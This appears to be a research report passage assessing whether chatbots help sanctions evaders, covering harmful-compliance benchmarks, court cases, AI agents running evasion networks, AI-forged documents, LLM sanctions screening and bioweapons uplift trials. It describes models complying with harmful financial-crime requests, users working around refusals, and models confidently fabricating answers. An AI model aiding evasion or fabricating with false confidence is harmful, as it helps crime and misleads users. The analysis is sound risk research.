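Dimino and colleagues don't report results by category, so none of these numbers is specific to sanctions. Even the worst model could have handled all 29 sanctions requests safely, since about 82 of its answers were not harmful, and the best model could have failed all 29. Results for sanctions alone would also have been imprecise, because a 50% failure rate on 29 requests has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

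The test used fairly small models that anyone can download and did not include the most advanced commercial systems. The researchers also gave every model background instructions that encouraged frank answers, so the failure rates probably overstate how often the same models would help a beginner who simply asked. Dimino and colleagues work for the AI company Domyn, but they don't seem to have protected its reputation, since they report that Domyn's own model gave harmful answers to 87.9% of requests.

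Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *FINTRUST*. They sent eleven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,000 direct requests about ten financial crimes, and most models resisted. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the eleven, graded all the answers, including its own, from 1 for resisting the request to 10 for a total violation. The ten crimes include money laundering and counterfeit financial documents but not sanctions evasion.

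The background instructions and the choice of models could explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks, and the wording of the requests could matter too. Dimino and colleagues conclude that models generally refuse openly harmful requests, such as those about weapons, but often fail to recognise financial misconduct. If that's right, sanctions evasion is especially hard for a model to recognise, because compliance officers and evaders ask about the same rules. But the published results of the only benchmark that covers sanctions evasion don't include the one that would settle this.

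### What a harmful answer is worth

Both finance benchmarks used AI models to judge whether an answer looks usable, without checking with a bank whether it would work. Three models can agree that an answer is detailed and practical even if the rule it relies on changed last month, and sanctions rules change often. By contrast, when NBC News collected chatbot answers about weapons, a biotechnology expert at Georgetown University reviewed ten of them for accuracy, according to a copy of the report at Awesome Capital (2025).

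A chatbot's correct answer is uplift only if it is better than what the shop owner could have got from a search engine or a hired agent, and neither benchmark includes that comparison.

Strise and the two research teams also used no human participants, so their tests can't show whether a beginner would understand a model's advice, believe it or be in a position to use it. A controlled study would give some people a chatbot and others only ordinary tools, set both groups the same task and compare how far they got.

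### Court records

If small evaders were relying on chatbots, some of them should eventually appear in court. Searches in English, German and Dutch found no defendant in a sanctions or export-control case from 2025 or 2026 who had consulted a chatbot about the rules or how to get around them. The searches did not cover every filing and may have missed some cases.

*AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026), a review by lawyers at the American firm Holland & Knight, supports the same conclusion. It covers recent enforcement actions related to AI and cybercrime, which concern North Korea's IT workers and scam networks in Southeast Asia, not a trader asking a chatbot for help. The review also lists six ways in which AI may help with sanctions evasion, such as producing false documents, but according to a footnote, the lawyers got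 the list by asking AI. The list is reasonable, but it is not evidence that evaders have used AI in these ways.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that small evaders don't use chatbots. Prosecutors who already have the defendants' messages to one another don't need a chatbot log, and may not mention one. Suppose half of all defendants had used a chatbot, and prosecutors mentioned it in one in 20 of those cases. Someone who read 40 filings would have a 36% chance of finding no mention of a chatbot.

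The filings are more useful for showing how people learn the rules without AI. In December 2025 American prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman, with conspiring to smuggle advanced Nvidia chips out of the United States. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025) recounts an interview with a worker whom Gong allegedly hired to handle the goods in warehouses. Nobody had told the worker what the job was for, but he already knew from the news and social media videos that such chips could not go to China. A chatbot adds little to that kind of knowledge, at least for well-known goods.

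### Which jobs can a chatbot help with?

A chatbot can help a beginner with part of each of the five jobs in the spindle deal. The ratings in the last column are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| Job | What a chatbot could do for a beginner | What would still stop the deal | Likely gain in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a seller | Suggest firms and write to them in their own language | A seller that checks its customers | Small |
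| Hiding the buyer | Explain company types and draft an inquiry | Needing a registered company and someone to answer for it | Small |
| Paperwork | Explain forms and draft documents quickly | A missing licence, or a statement that someone checks | Small to moderate |
| Payment | Explain why a bank has asked a question | No account, or a bank that reports the payment | Very small |
| Transport | Explain customs terms | A carrier or customs officer who stops the goods | Small |

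A beginner would gain most from a chatbot's help with paperwork, but a case from March 2026 shows how little a signed form can achieve. American prosecutors accused three people of trying to get AI servers to China by ordering them in the names of companies in Thailand. According to the US Department of Justice, one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. He signed a certificate that they were not bound for China, and later paid over $20 million towards the order. The sale fell through when a further review couldn't verify the Thai customer, and an order for another 500 servers also failed, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro alerted the authorities, according to The Daily Signal.

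If the allegations are true, the defendants had the right form and a lot of money but no customer who would pass a check. A chatbot could have improved their emails, but it could not have supplied that customer. Sellers probably look less closely at a $5,000 spindle than at a $170 million order, so better paperwork might help a small evader more than a large one. But a small evader's paperwork might already be good enough without a chatbot.

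Help with drafting can also come too late. In a related case, *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) alleges that Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company, and others made up a story to persuade the Commerce Department to release chips it had detained. An undercover agent had already visited the warehouse and watched people disguise the goods, so the department had good reason not to believe the story, however well a chatbot might have written it.

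Hiding the buyer also involves writing, but ordinary emails were already enough to get offers of anonymous companies in the 2012 shell-company experiment. Advice helps least with payment. In 2022 a Dutch bank reported suspicious transactions by a small electronics exporter, and the report led investigators to its owner, according to NL Times' *Dutch suspect evaded sanctions by exporting microchips to Russia through third countries* (2023). He had founded the company in 2016 and had been selling about €130,000 worth of computer parts a month to Russia before the invasion of Ukraine, so he already had customers, suppliers and a bank account. This happened before ChatGPT came out, but a chatbot couldn't have stopped the bank from seeing the payments.

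Advice helps people more when they already have access. Suppose a deal needs both competent planning and a bank account that keeps working, and a chatbot raises the chance that the planning is good enough from 50% to 90%. A beginner with a 10% chance of getting a suitable account would go from a 5% chance of success to 9%, a gain of 4 percentage points. An established trader whose account has an 80% chance of lasting would go from 40% to 72%, a gain of 32 points.

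The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold whenever a deal needs both access and knowledge and the chatbot improves only knowledge. This suggests that the small evader to worry about is more likely to be an honest trading firm with accounts and suppliers, tempted for the first time after losing a market to sanctions, than a complete novice. Even for that firm, the gain could be much less than 32 points, because an experienced trader already knows the paperwork and can ask a freight forwarder about the rest. The men who ran KanRus, the aircraft-parts exporter in Kansas, had both the access and the knowledge, so a chatbot would have added little to what they knew.

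### When a chatbot makes things worse

Small evaders seem particularly exposed to negative uplift because they are least able to spot a bad answer. Hu and colleagues tested for false confidence by asking models questions about financial documents after removing the numbers needed to answer them. The models should have declined, but they confidently answered between 15.6% and 37.8% of the questions.

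The models' stated confidence gave almost no warning that an answer was made up. Models could label their answers to these impossible questions as certain or uncertain, and every model labelled at least 79% of its made-up answers as certain. For GPT-4.1 the share was 96%. The questions were about company accounts, not export law, and newer models may do better. Still, a beginner who treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy could easily be misled.

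An answer can also be true but incomplete. American exporters generally have to file export information with the government for shipments worth $2,500 or more, as O'Neill explains in the Gong complaint. They must also file for cheaper goods that need a licence. If a chatbot mentioned only the $2,500 threshold, the seller of a $900 controlled part would believe no filing was necessary. A professional freight forwarder would probably have asked what the part was.

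An evader who makes a mistake like this could lose the shipment or draw attention to the next one. The danger may be greater for someone who would have dropped the idea without the chatbot. If they follow a fluent plan and pay a supplier, but then fail the bank's checks, they have lost money and created a record.

A conversation with a chatbot could become evidence. No chatbot log has come to light in these cases, but prosecutors rely heavily on other private messages. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the accused in the server case wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us", and that the exchange is now in the court file along with more than a dozen others. In a 2025 case about chips sent to China through Malaysia, investigators seized two defendants' phones and found incriminating messages, according to the US Department of Justice. Investigators searching a phone for messages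 could also find its chatbot history.

Such a log might be more damaging than its content suggests, because criminal cases often depend on whether the defendant knew that the deal was illegal. Even an innocent question about whether a part needs a licence would help to prove that. Dmitrii Ovsiannikov's email to the British Foreign Office had much the same effect in his case. A search history can also show such knowledge, but people tend to explain their situation at greater length to a chatbot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also told NBC News that their safeguards include alerting an employee or the police if a user seems intent on causing harm, according to Awesome Capital's copy of the report. It is unclear how often they would do so over a banned machine part.

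### People who want to comply

Most people who ask a chatbot about sanctions probably want to obey them. A small exporter has to work out whether a sale needs a licence, and may have no lawyer on staff. A chatbot can explain the terms and help the exporter prepare questions for the authorities. It might lead a few would-be evaders to apply for a licence instead, which would count as negative uplift for evasion even though the user is better off.

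Honest users get the same confidently worded mistakes as evaders, and good intentions don't fully protect them because American civil liability is strict. Suppose a lawyer would charge an exporter $500 to check whether a new customer belongs to a sanctioned owner, and a chatbot does it for almost nothing. At the 2025 maximum penalty of $377,700 per violation, the exporter loses money on average if relying on the chatbot raises the chance of a penalty by more than about 1 in 750. Most penalties are probably well below the maximum, and lawyers make mistakes too, so the chatbot may still be worth using for a first look, but it would be a bad idea to ship controlled goods based only on its answer.

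Refusals hurt these users as well. Dimino and colleagues published a softened example of a sanctions request from their benchmark, to avoid printing anything useful to criminals. The request is about how firms detect evasion and what they should do when a customer may be on a sanctions list. A new compliance officer could ask the same thing. The severity score gives a model more credit for lawful guidance than for a bare refusal, but every request in the benchmark is meant to be hostile, so the benchmark can't measure how often a cautious model refuses honest users.

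If 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether a machine part needs an export licence and ten of them hope to evade the rules, refusing everyone fails the 990 legitimate exporters, and the other ten can still read the rule on the Commerce Department's website.

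## Would more capable AI favour evaders or enforcers?

Arnold, who served on the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, expects AI to do more than advise evaders. He predicts that it will run whole evasion schemes, overwhelm manual checks with convincing documents, and keep networks going after police arrest their leaders. Banks have AI too, and experiments suggest that it could save them a lot of work, but none of these experiments includes an evader who adapts. On present evidence, AI seems more likely to make existing networks larger and tidier than to replace the people in them, and it's unclear whether evaders or enforcers will gain more.

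### From helping with a scheme to running it

A7 used GPT-4o only for separate tasks, translating names and reading receipts. Arnold calls this AI-assisted evasion. Over the next three to five years, he expects evaders to move to AI-enabled evasion, in which AI runs the whole scheme.

He doesn't apply the distinction consistently. In a later passage, he defines AI-enabled evasion as using AI to drive evasion through automation and scale, a definition that is much easier to meet. He also calls the methods of North Korea's IT workers AI-enabled, though writing cover letters and altering faces in interviews are separate tasks. The title of his 2025 RUSI commentary, *Beware the Robots*, also claims that AI-enabled evasion "is here", which he has not shown by his stricter definition.

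He researched the 2026 paper from June to November 2025, with funding from the US State Department. He interviewed AI experts, talked informally to others, such as people in intergovernmental organisations, and read official reports and other literature. This is a reasonable way to collect possible threats, but it can't show how common they are. He doesn't mention interviewing any facilitators, who would know which parts of their work are hard to automate.

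| Activity | What Arnold reports as already happening | What he expects or thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and documents | IT workers' invented personas and altered faces, and banks' reports of suspected deepfakes | Consistent sets of false trade documents, in huge numbers |
| Shell companies | People run them and make mistakes | AI runs large networks that lie dormant until needed |
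| Cryptocurrency | North Korea and Iran use it to raise or move money | AI varies transfers to avoid tracing |
| Testing defences | No specific case | AI looks for weak points in screening and customs checks |
| Running a scheme | No specific case | Agents move money and regroup after arrests |

His summary says that proliferators are "beginning to use" AI to probe screening systems, but the chapter on the subject describes only what such AI could do. FATF's *Horizon Scan Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) likewise describes laundering run entirely by AI agents as a potential risk. It says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases but doesn't identify which ones.

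### Could an agent replace a facilitator?

Arnold also writes that evaders will still need intermediaries and opaque financial structures, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that arrests will matter much less. Police and sanctions agencies try to remove key people because a network may need months to replace them. He argues that software agents lack this weakness because anyone can copy them instantly. But A7's sub-agents are companies with bank accounts, and copying the software that does a company's paperwork doesn't create another bank account.

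AI agents in late 2026 can carry out long office tasks with little supervision, so they could probably do most of the work a facilitator does at a computer. The table shows our rough judgement of what would be left.

| Function | What an agent could do | What the network would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rules | Read new sanctions lists and enforcement notices every day | Little else |
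| Maintaining companies | Track deadlines, draft filings and keep details consistent | A legal person to own or direct each company |
| Making payments | Prepare and send instructions, then match the receipts | The bank's continuing consent |
| Dealing with suppliers | Write, translate and follow up | A supplier who trusts the buyer |
| Holding clients' money | Keep the accounts | Capital, and clients who trust someone to pay out |
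| Moving cash and goods | Arrange times and carriers | People and vehicles, and customs clearance for goods |

Even FATF's most automated scenarios include people. In one, AI agents launder millions of dollars a month by making small payments through hundreds of accounts. The accounts belong to people who let criminals use them, and any of these people could talk to the police. In another, an AI agent researches weak jurisdictions for a sanctions-evasion specialist at a small firm that sets up companies.

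The main exception is a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details. FATF reports that criminals in one jurisdiction merged information from stolen identity documents with suspects' own details, then used the merged identities to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. If that worked for company accounts that send millions of dollars abroad, AI would supply institutional access, which is the hardest thing for networks to get. But the cases FATF describes are scams, and a bank is likely to check a trading company with large foreign payments more closely than a new personal account.

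Arresting a manager might therefore achieve less than it does now, because an agent could keep the books and send payments for a while after the arrest. Closing accounts and sanctioning the companies behind them would still hurt the evaders. Investigators would also have good reason to seize the agent's records, which could be more complete than a manager's memory.

### The tanker *Koti*

Arnold's best argument may be about mistakes. Someone who runs hundreds of shell companies has to keep track of each one's address, directors and filings, and investigators often find a network because somebody made a mistake.

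His example is the *Koti*, a Panama-flagged tanker that South Korea detained over a transfer of oil to a North Korean ship in late 2017. He writes that several registration errors led the UN's investigators to networks they hadn't known about. The UN panel's report (2018) gives a different account. The registration listed a management company in Dalian, China, as the ship's operator. The owner said this was an error and "corrected" it by registering itself instead. But correspondence showed that the Dalian company had also registered the identification numbers of the owner and the ship's safety manager.

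The panel then recognised the company's contact person from an earlier case. It described him as an associate of a man connected with the *Jie Shun*, a ship on which Egypt had found 30,000 North Korean rocket-propelled grenades. He denied any contact with that man.

The original registration may have been accurate but inconvenient. More careful paperwork might have kept the Dalian company's name off the record, but a person linked the company to the other networks. Networks reuse the same people because they trust them, and AI can't easily supply more people they trust.

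Convincing documents can also contradict physical evidence. The UN panel found coal shipments whose papers had authentic stamps but listed ports the ships had never visited. One ship's papers recorded it loading at a Russian port on 31 August 2017, but satellite images showed it loading in North Korea that day.

### Why fewer mistakes could matter more than advice

Suppose a network has 300 companies, each company files ten documents a year, and one document in 1,000 contains a mistake that an investigator could use. The network would make about three mistakes a year and have a 5% chance of making none. If AI reduced the rate to one in 10,000, the chance of making none would rise to 74%. A small evader with one company already has a 99% chance of making none at the original rate, so greater accuracy helps the large network far more. Better advice would probably help the network less than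 greater accuracy, because the network's staff already know how to evade sanctions.

But the benefit disappears if the network grows as fast as its accuracy improves. With 3,000 companies and a tenth of the error rate, the network again makes three mistakes a year. Arnold expects AI to increase both scale and accuracy, and their effects on the number of mistakes partly cancel out.

Mistakes made by AI can also be easier to link to one another, because one model may repeat the same mistake for every company, whereas ten clerks would probably make different ones. In one FATF case, a bank asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises, and the bank's software detected that the background closely resembled a forged document from another high-risk customer. FATF doesn't say whether AI made the pictures, but a network that generates hundreds of shopfront pictures with one tool risks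 being caught in the same way.

### Do AI-made documents pass checks?

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, lists AI-generated documents that got past automated know-your-customer checks among its documented cases. It also cites American warnings from 2024 that criminals were using generative AI to fabricate or alter identity documents for bank and loan fraud. But the documented cases don't show how often AI-generated documents pass these checks, and conventional forgeries might have passed them too.

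*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) tested several open-source models, which could imitate a document's general appearance but not the features that distinguish a genuine one. A forgery may still pass if the bank doesn't inspect those features, for example because the customer sent a poor image. In that case the bank's check is the weakness, and a less capable model might have been good enough.

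Software for detecting AI-made images does not yet reliably catch fake documents. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on AI-altered versions of 545 photographs of real documents, such as receipts and tickets. When set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine images, the best detector caught 59% of the AI-made documents, compared with 73% of AI-made versions of ordinary photographs. If ten documents in a batch of 1,000 were fake, a bank using it would catch about six and wrongly flag about 50 genuine ones. Training detectors on documents closed part of the gap. The comparison used only photographed documents, so it may be a poor guide to invoices that arrive as digital files.

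Arnold worries more about quantity, since people still do much of the checking. But an overwhelmed bank might well delay or refuse applications rather than let everyone through, because American civil liability is strict. Much of the harm would then fall on honest customers. A customs office that has to keep goods moving may have less choice.

### Can AI help banks match names?

Banks could also use AI to complete more checks. Their software generally compares customers with sanctions lists by fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are. This produces many false positives (alerts about innocent customers), and staff have to clear each one.

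Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested language models on sanctions screening at the US Federal Reserve Board. They paired each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from American sanctions lists with an identical copy, a plausible variant, a similar-looking entry that was not a match, and an unrelated entry. Each of eight models made the resulting 2,756 comparisons. The four larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy-matching method and found 11% more true matches. With the same reduction, a bank that clears 1,000 false alerts a day would have 80 left.

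The larger models took three minutes on average to make 400 comparisons that fuzzy matching finished in seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield suggest sending only doubtful cases to a model, which cut the running time by 45% without reducing accuracy.

The test was easier than a bank's job in several ways. The models compared two entries at a time instead of searching a whole list, and the test included no personal names. The entries came from ten countries that mainly use the Latin alphabet, while Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on the American lists. GPT-4o helped write the variants, and a determined evader might find harder ones.

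*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) partly fills this gap with 756,000 pairs of entries from 45 jurisdictions, which analysts had labelled as matching or not. Language models scored 98–99% and a rule-based method 91.3%, but the models still had trouble with names written in different scripts.

A more recent test shows why banks shouldn't leave the decision entirely to a model. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, invented 12,200 bank customers, 1,200 of them representing people on the British or EU lists. Three models that a bank could run on its own computers then decided which alerts to clear. A simple rule based on dates of birth sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a senior investigator, while the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9. But the models also wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people whose alerts they reviewed.

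Huyut had decided in advance to count a model as safe if the data ruled out a miss rate for listed people more than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed, but Huyut then discovered that a programming mistake had given 21 of the listed people the wrong kind of birth date. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed. Fuzzy matching, the step before the models, caused an even larger problem. It found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names appeared in Turkish spellings, so the others never produced the right alert.

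The 2% miss rate could also be much higher against someone trying to avoid detection. Each model tended to make its own kind of mistake, so an evader who found one such weakness could exploit it repeatedly, including at other banks that use the same model.

Even perfect name-matching won't catch a front company that isn't on any list. A7's sub-agents were useful because banks didn't know who was behind them. Fewer false alerts would help catch such companies only if banks used the time saved to investigate their customers, and a bank might cut staff instead.

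### Project Hertha

Banks can look for unlisted accounts by examining how money moves. *Project Hertha*, a 2025 experiment by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types.

Banks found 44% of the illicit accounts on their own and 49% when they also used risk scores from the payment system, which has data on transfers between all the banks. For types of scheme absent from the models' training data, the share rose from 33% to 41%. In a country with 18,000 illicit accounts, the five-point overall gain would mean finding 900 more. Some complex schemes that spread accounts across several banks became twice as easy to detect, which is promising because A7 also spreads its payments across many companies.

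The banks in Hertha's baseline already used machine learning, so the experiment measured the benefit of adding information from the payment system. It doesn't estimate what banks gain from AI, though Arnold cites it as evidence that AI outperforms rule-based systems.

Hertha also weakens Arnold's argument that evaders have better data. He notes that they can train AI on leaked financial records and anything else they find, while privacy law limits what banks can share. But the payment system's models found 39% of illicit accounts when trained on confirmed cases, and only 6% when they just looked for unusual behaviour. Banks and the authorities have many of the confirmed cases, whereas an evader mainly learns whether its own payments went through. Arnold suggests that an evader could send small payments to find out what triggers an alert, but each one puts the account at risk.

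The experiment wasn't designed to study sanctions evasion. It included no business accounts, sanctions lists or company ownership records, and it covered only one country. Experts designed the criminal schemes, so real criminals might be harder to catch. A network that pays Chinese suppliers through trading companies in third countries could look quite different from these schemes.

### When banks change their checks

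Banks respond to new methods of evasion, so an uplift measurement can soon be out of date. In the invented cases below, an evader sends a bank a forged document, and the percentages are the chances that it passes.

| How the bank responds | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| It starts calling the supposed issuer | 40% without AI, 60% with AI | 10% with or without AI |
| It starts using software that catches crude forgeries | 60% with or without AI | 20% without AI, 50% with AI |

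In the first case, a study done before the change would find an uplift of 20 percentage points, which would be too high afterwards because the phone call makes the quality of the forgery irrelevant. In the second, the study would find no uplift, but an uplift of 30 points would appear once the bank improved its software, and an evader who had used AI for convenience would then need it.

Yet in the second case the evader with AI does worse than before, passing 50% of the time instead of 60%. Uplift measures how much an evader would lose by giving up AI while the bank's checks stay the same. To find out whether AI favours evaders overall, we would have to compare their current success rate with the rate if neither side had AI. If the bank's new software also depends on AI, the overall effect in this example is a ten-point gain for the bank, even though the evader's uplift is large.

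The result also depends on how quickly each side adapts. Arnold notes that North Korea was using cryptocurrency by 2016 and that serious enforcement took several years to catch up. Banks may also be slow to adopt AI, partly because they have to explain its decisions to regulators. Huyut points out that from July 2027, EU rules will require "meaningful human intervention" when banks use AI to decide whether to accept or keep a customer. Evaders face no such requirement. But a network that loses its accounts has to persuade other banks to open new ones, and an AI agent can't make those banks decide faster.

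## Whom do existing uplift studies compare, and what did they find?

Human uplift trials compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools, a comparison that the chatbot tests on financial crime left out. The difference between the two groups' average results is an estimate of U. Its meaning depends on who takes part (the comparison population) and what the people without AI may use (the control condition, which stands in for *b*). The most developed trials concern biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Participants write plans, answer questions or practise ordinary laboratory techniques, but do not build weapons.

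### The novice in the safety frameworks

Many of these trials are meant to help an AI company decide whether to release a model. The companies' safety frameworks, which guide these decisions, focus mostly on people with little expertise. In 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, explain that Anthropic designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

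Other companies use similar language. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of several frameworks. Amazon's refers to a "non-subject matter expert" and OpenAI's to "novice actors". Google DeepMind's includes "medium resourced" actors, which describes resources more than education. Meta's baseline includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI, so Meta is asking what a new model adds to older ones.

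The frameworks differ more on cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind compares a model's effect with what attackers could do "without generative AI". OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what the model can do without comparing it to a baseline, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

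Financial crime does not fit well into existing uplift research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks and found that they concentrate on preset categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks outside those categories. This focus on preset categories probably explains why the best uplift trials are about weapons.

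### Two trials from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early controlled trial run for RAND, an American research institute. Researchers in three-person teams played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and a language model from summer 2023. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks on a written attack plan. The teams could use only English-language sources and could not use the dark web.

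Four experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility, and four others scored them on the same scale for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which falls further below the ordinary average the more the scores differ. A plan that scores 9 and 1 has an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of 3. This suits any project that fails if one part fails, as the spindle deal does without a bank account.

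Teams with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one, and no plan was good enough to carry out. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time (p = 0.64).

The test covered only 12 teams, though people often cite it as a result from 15, as Gupta and colleagues do. The other three teams all had a language model, so their scores can't show uplift. Two of them had little experience of either biology or language models, and came last and third from last. The third, made up of skilled language-model users, got the highest score of all, 5.24, but its biology score seems to have come from careful reading of scientific papers. It also led the next team by only 0.13, and it finished late and missed the final round of scoring, which lowered every other team's marks by more than half a point on average.

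With so few teams, the trial could have missed a useful gain. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.3 points worse with a model to 0.9 points better. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the guarded models of 2023 didn't transform attack planning, but weak evidence about newer ones. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users, but these examples, like red-team transcripts, lack a baseline.

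OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger and much shorter trial. Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions in a supervised session of up to five hours. Outside experts marked the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

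GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it ran, although the result for total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only test. OpenAI argues that ordinary significance tests suit this work poorly because they are designed to limit false alarms, and missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

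The experts' larger gain from AI could come from their knowledge, from the version of GPT-4 they used, or from both. They had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get past its refusals. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended.

### Anthropic's planning trials

In 2025 Anthropic ran its own planning trials to compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people, hired through two contracting firms, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans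 against a detailed list of the steps involved.

Gupta and colleagues list an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These are ratios of marks for written plans, so they don't mean that people with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as likely to succeed. The list omits the control group's marks, so readers can't tell from the ratios how many marks participants gained. Each group had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusually able participants could change the average substantially.

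The earlier Anthropic trials in the same list found less uplift. One from 2024 gave 30 experts different versions of Claude 3 or no model and found no significant uplift. A laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift.

Anthropic has since compared models with one another as well as with the internet. *RSP Evaluations*, outside notes on the safety report for its Mythos Preview model, reports that participants with Mythos Preview in a virology trial made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6. This comparison measures only how much the newer model added over the older one.

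### In the laboratory

A plan can earn good marks even if its author couldn't carry it out. Two groups of researchers therefore watched beginners do real laboratory work.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory two attempts each at a common, roughly three-day experiment with bacteria. None had done such work before. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the control group and three in the AI group finished. By the end of the second, three in the control group and four in the AI group had finished.

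Even the first-attempt gap is weak evidence. If o1 had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, so the trial didn't measure how many would have finished without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues present it as a pilot and conclude that their task was too easy. If most people can finish a task without AI, there is little room for AI to raise the completion rate.

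In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

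The control group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post questions on them. The researchers blocked email and messaging for everyone, so nobody could ask a friend for help. The other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers divided them into groups.

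Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). U was therefore −1.4 percentage points (p = 0.759). With only nine successes among 153 people, this estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

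The intermediate results look better for AI. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, and those with a model succeeded about six days sooner. The p-value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, or 0.025 among people who attended nearly every session. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a limit of 0.005 for new causal claims, which neither figure meets. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

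The participants' records suggest why the gains were modest. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. People with a model asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, presumably because it shows what a technique looks like. Over the eight weeks, people with language models came to find them less helpful, and those without became more convinced they were missing out.

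Four people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI to help them study, which would shrink the measured gap between the groups. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but such use will get harder to prevent as AI spreads into search engines and other everyday software.

### Questions at a computer

The largest figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which involved no laboratory work. The study gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and computing problems from eight sets of tests. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

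The overall average of 4.16 seems inconsistent with Zhang and colleagues' statement that the largest gain on any one test was about fourfold, since an average should be well below the largest gain. The 4.16 may be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. If someone without AI gets 10% of the questions right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise that to about 32%, roughly three times as many. If they start at 50%, it would raise the share to 81%, only 1.6 times as many.

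The 57 participants also did different tasks. Ten with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program in Python, usually did one long task each, either with or without AI. Some participants already had experience testing language models, which makes them better at using them than the average novice.

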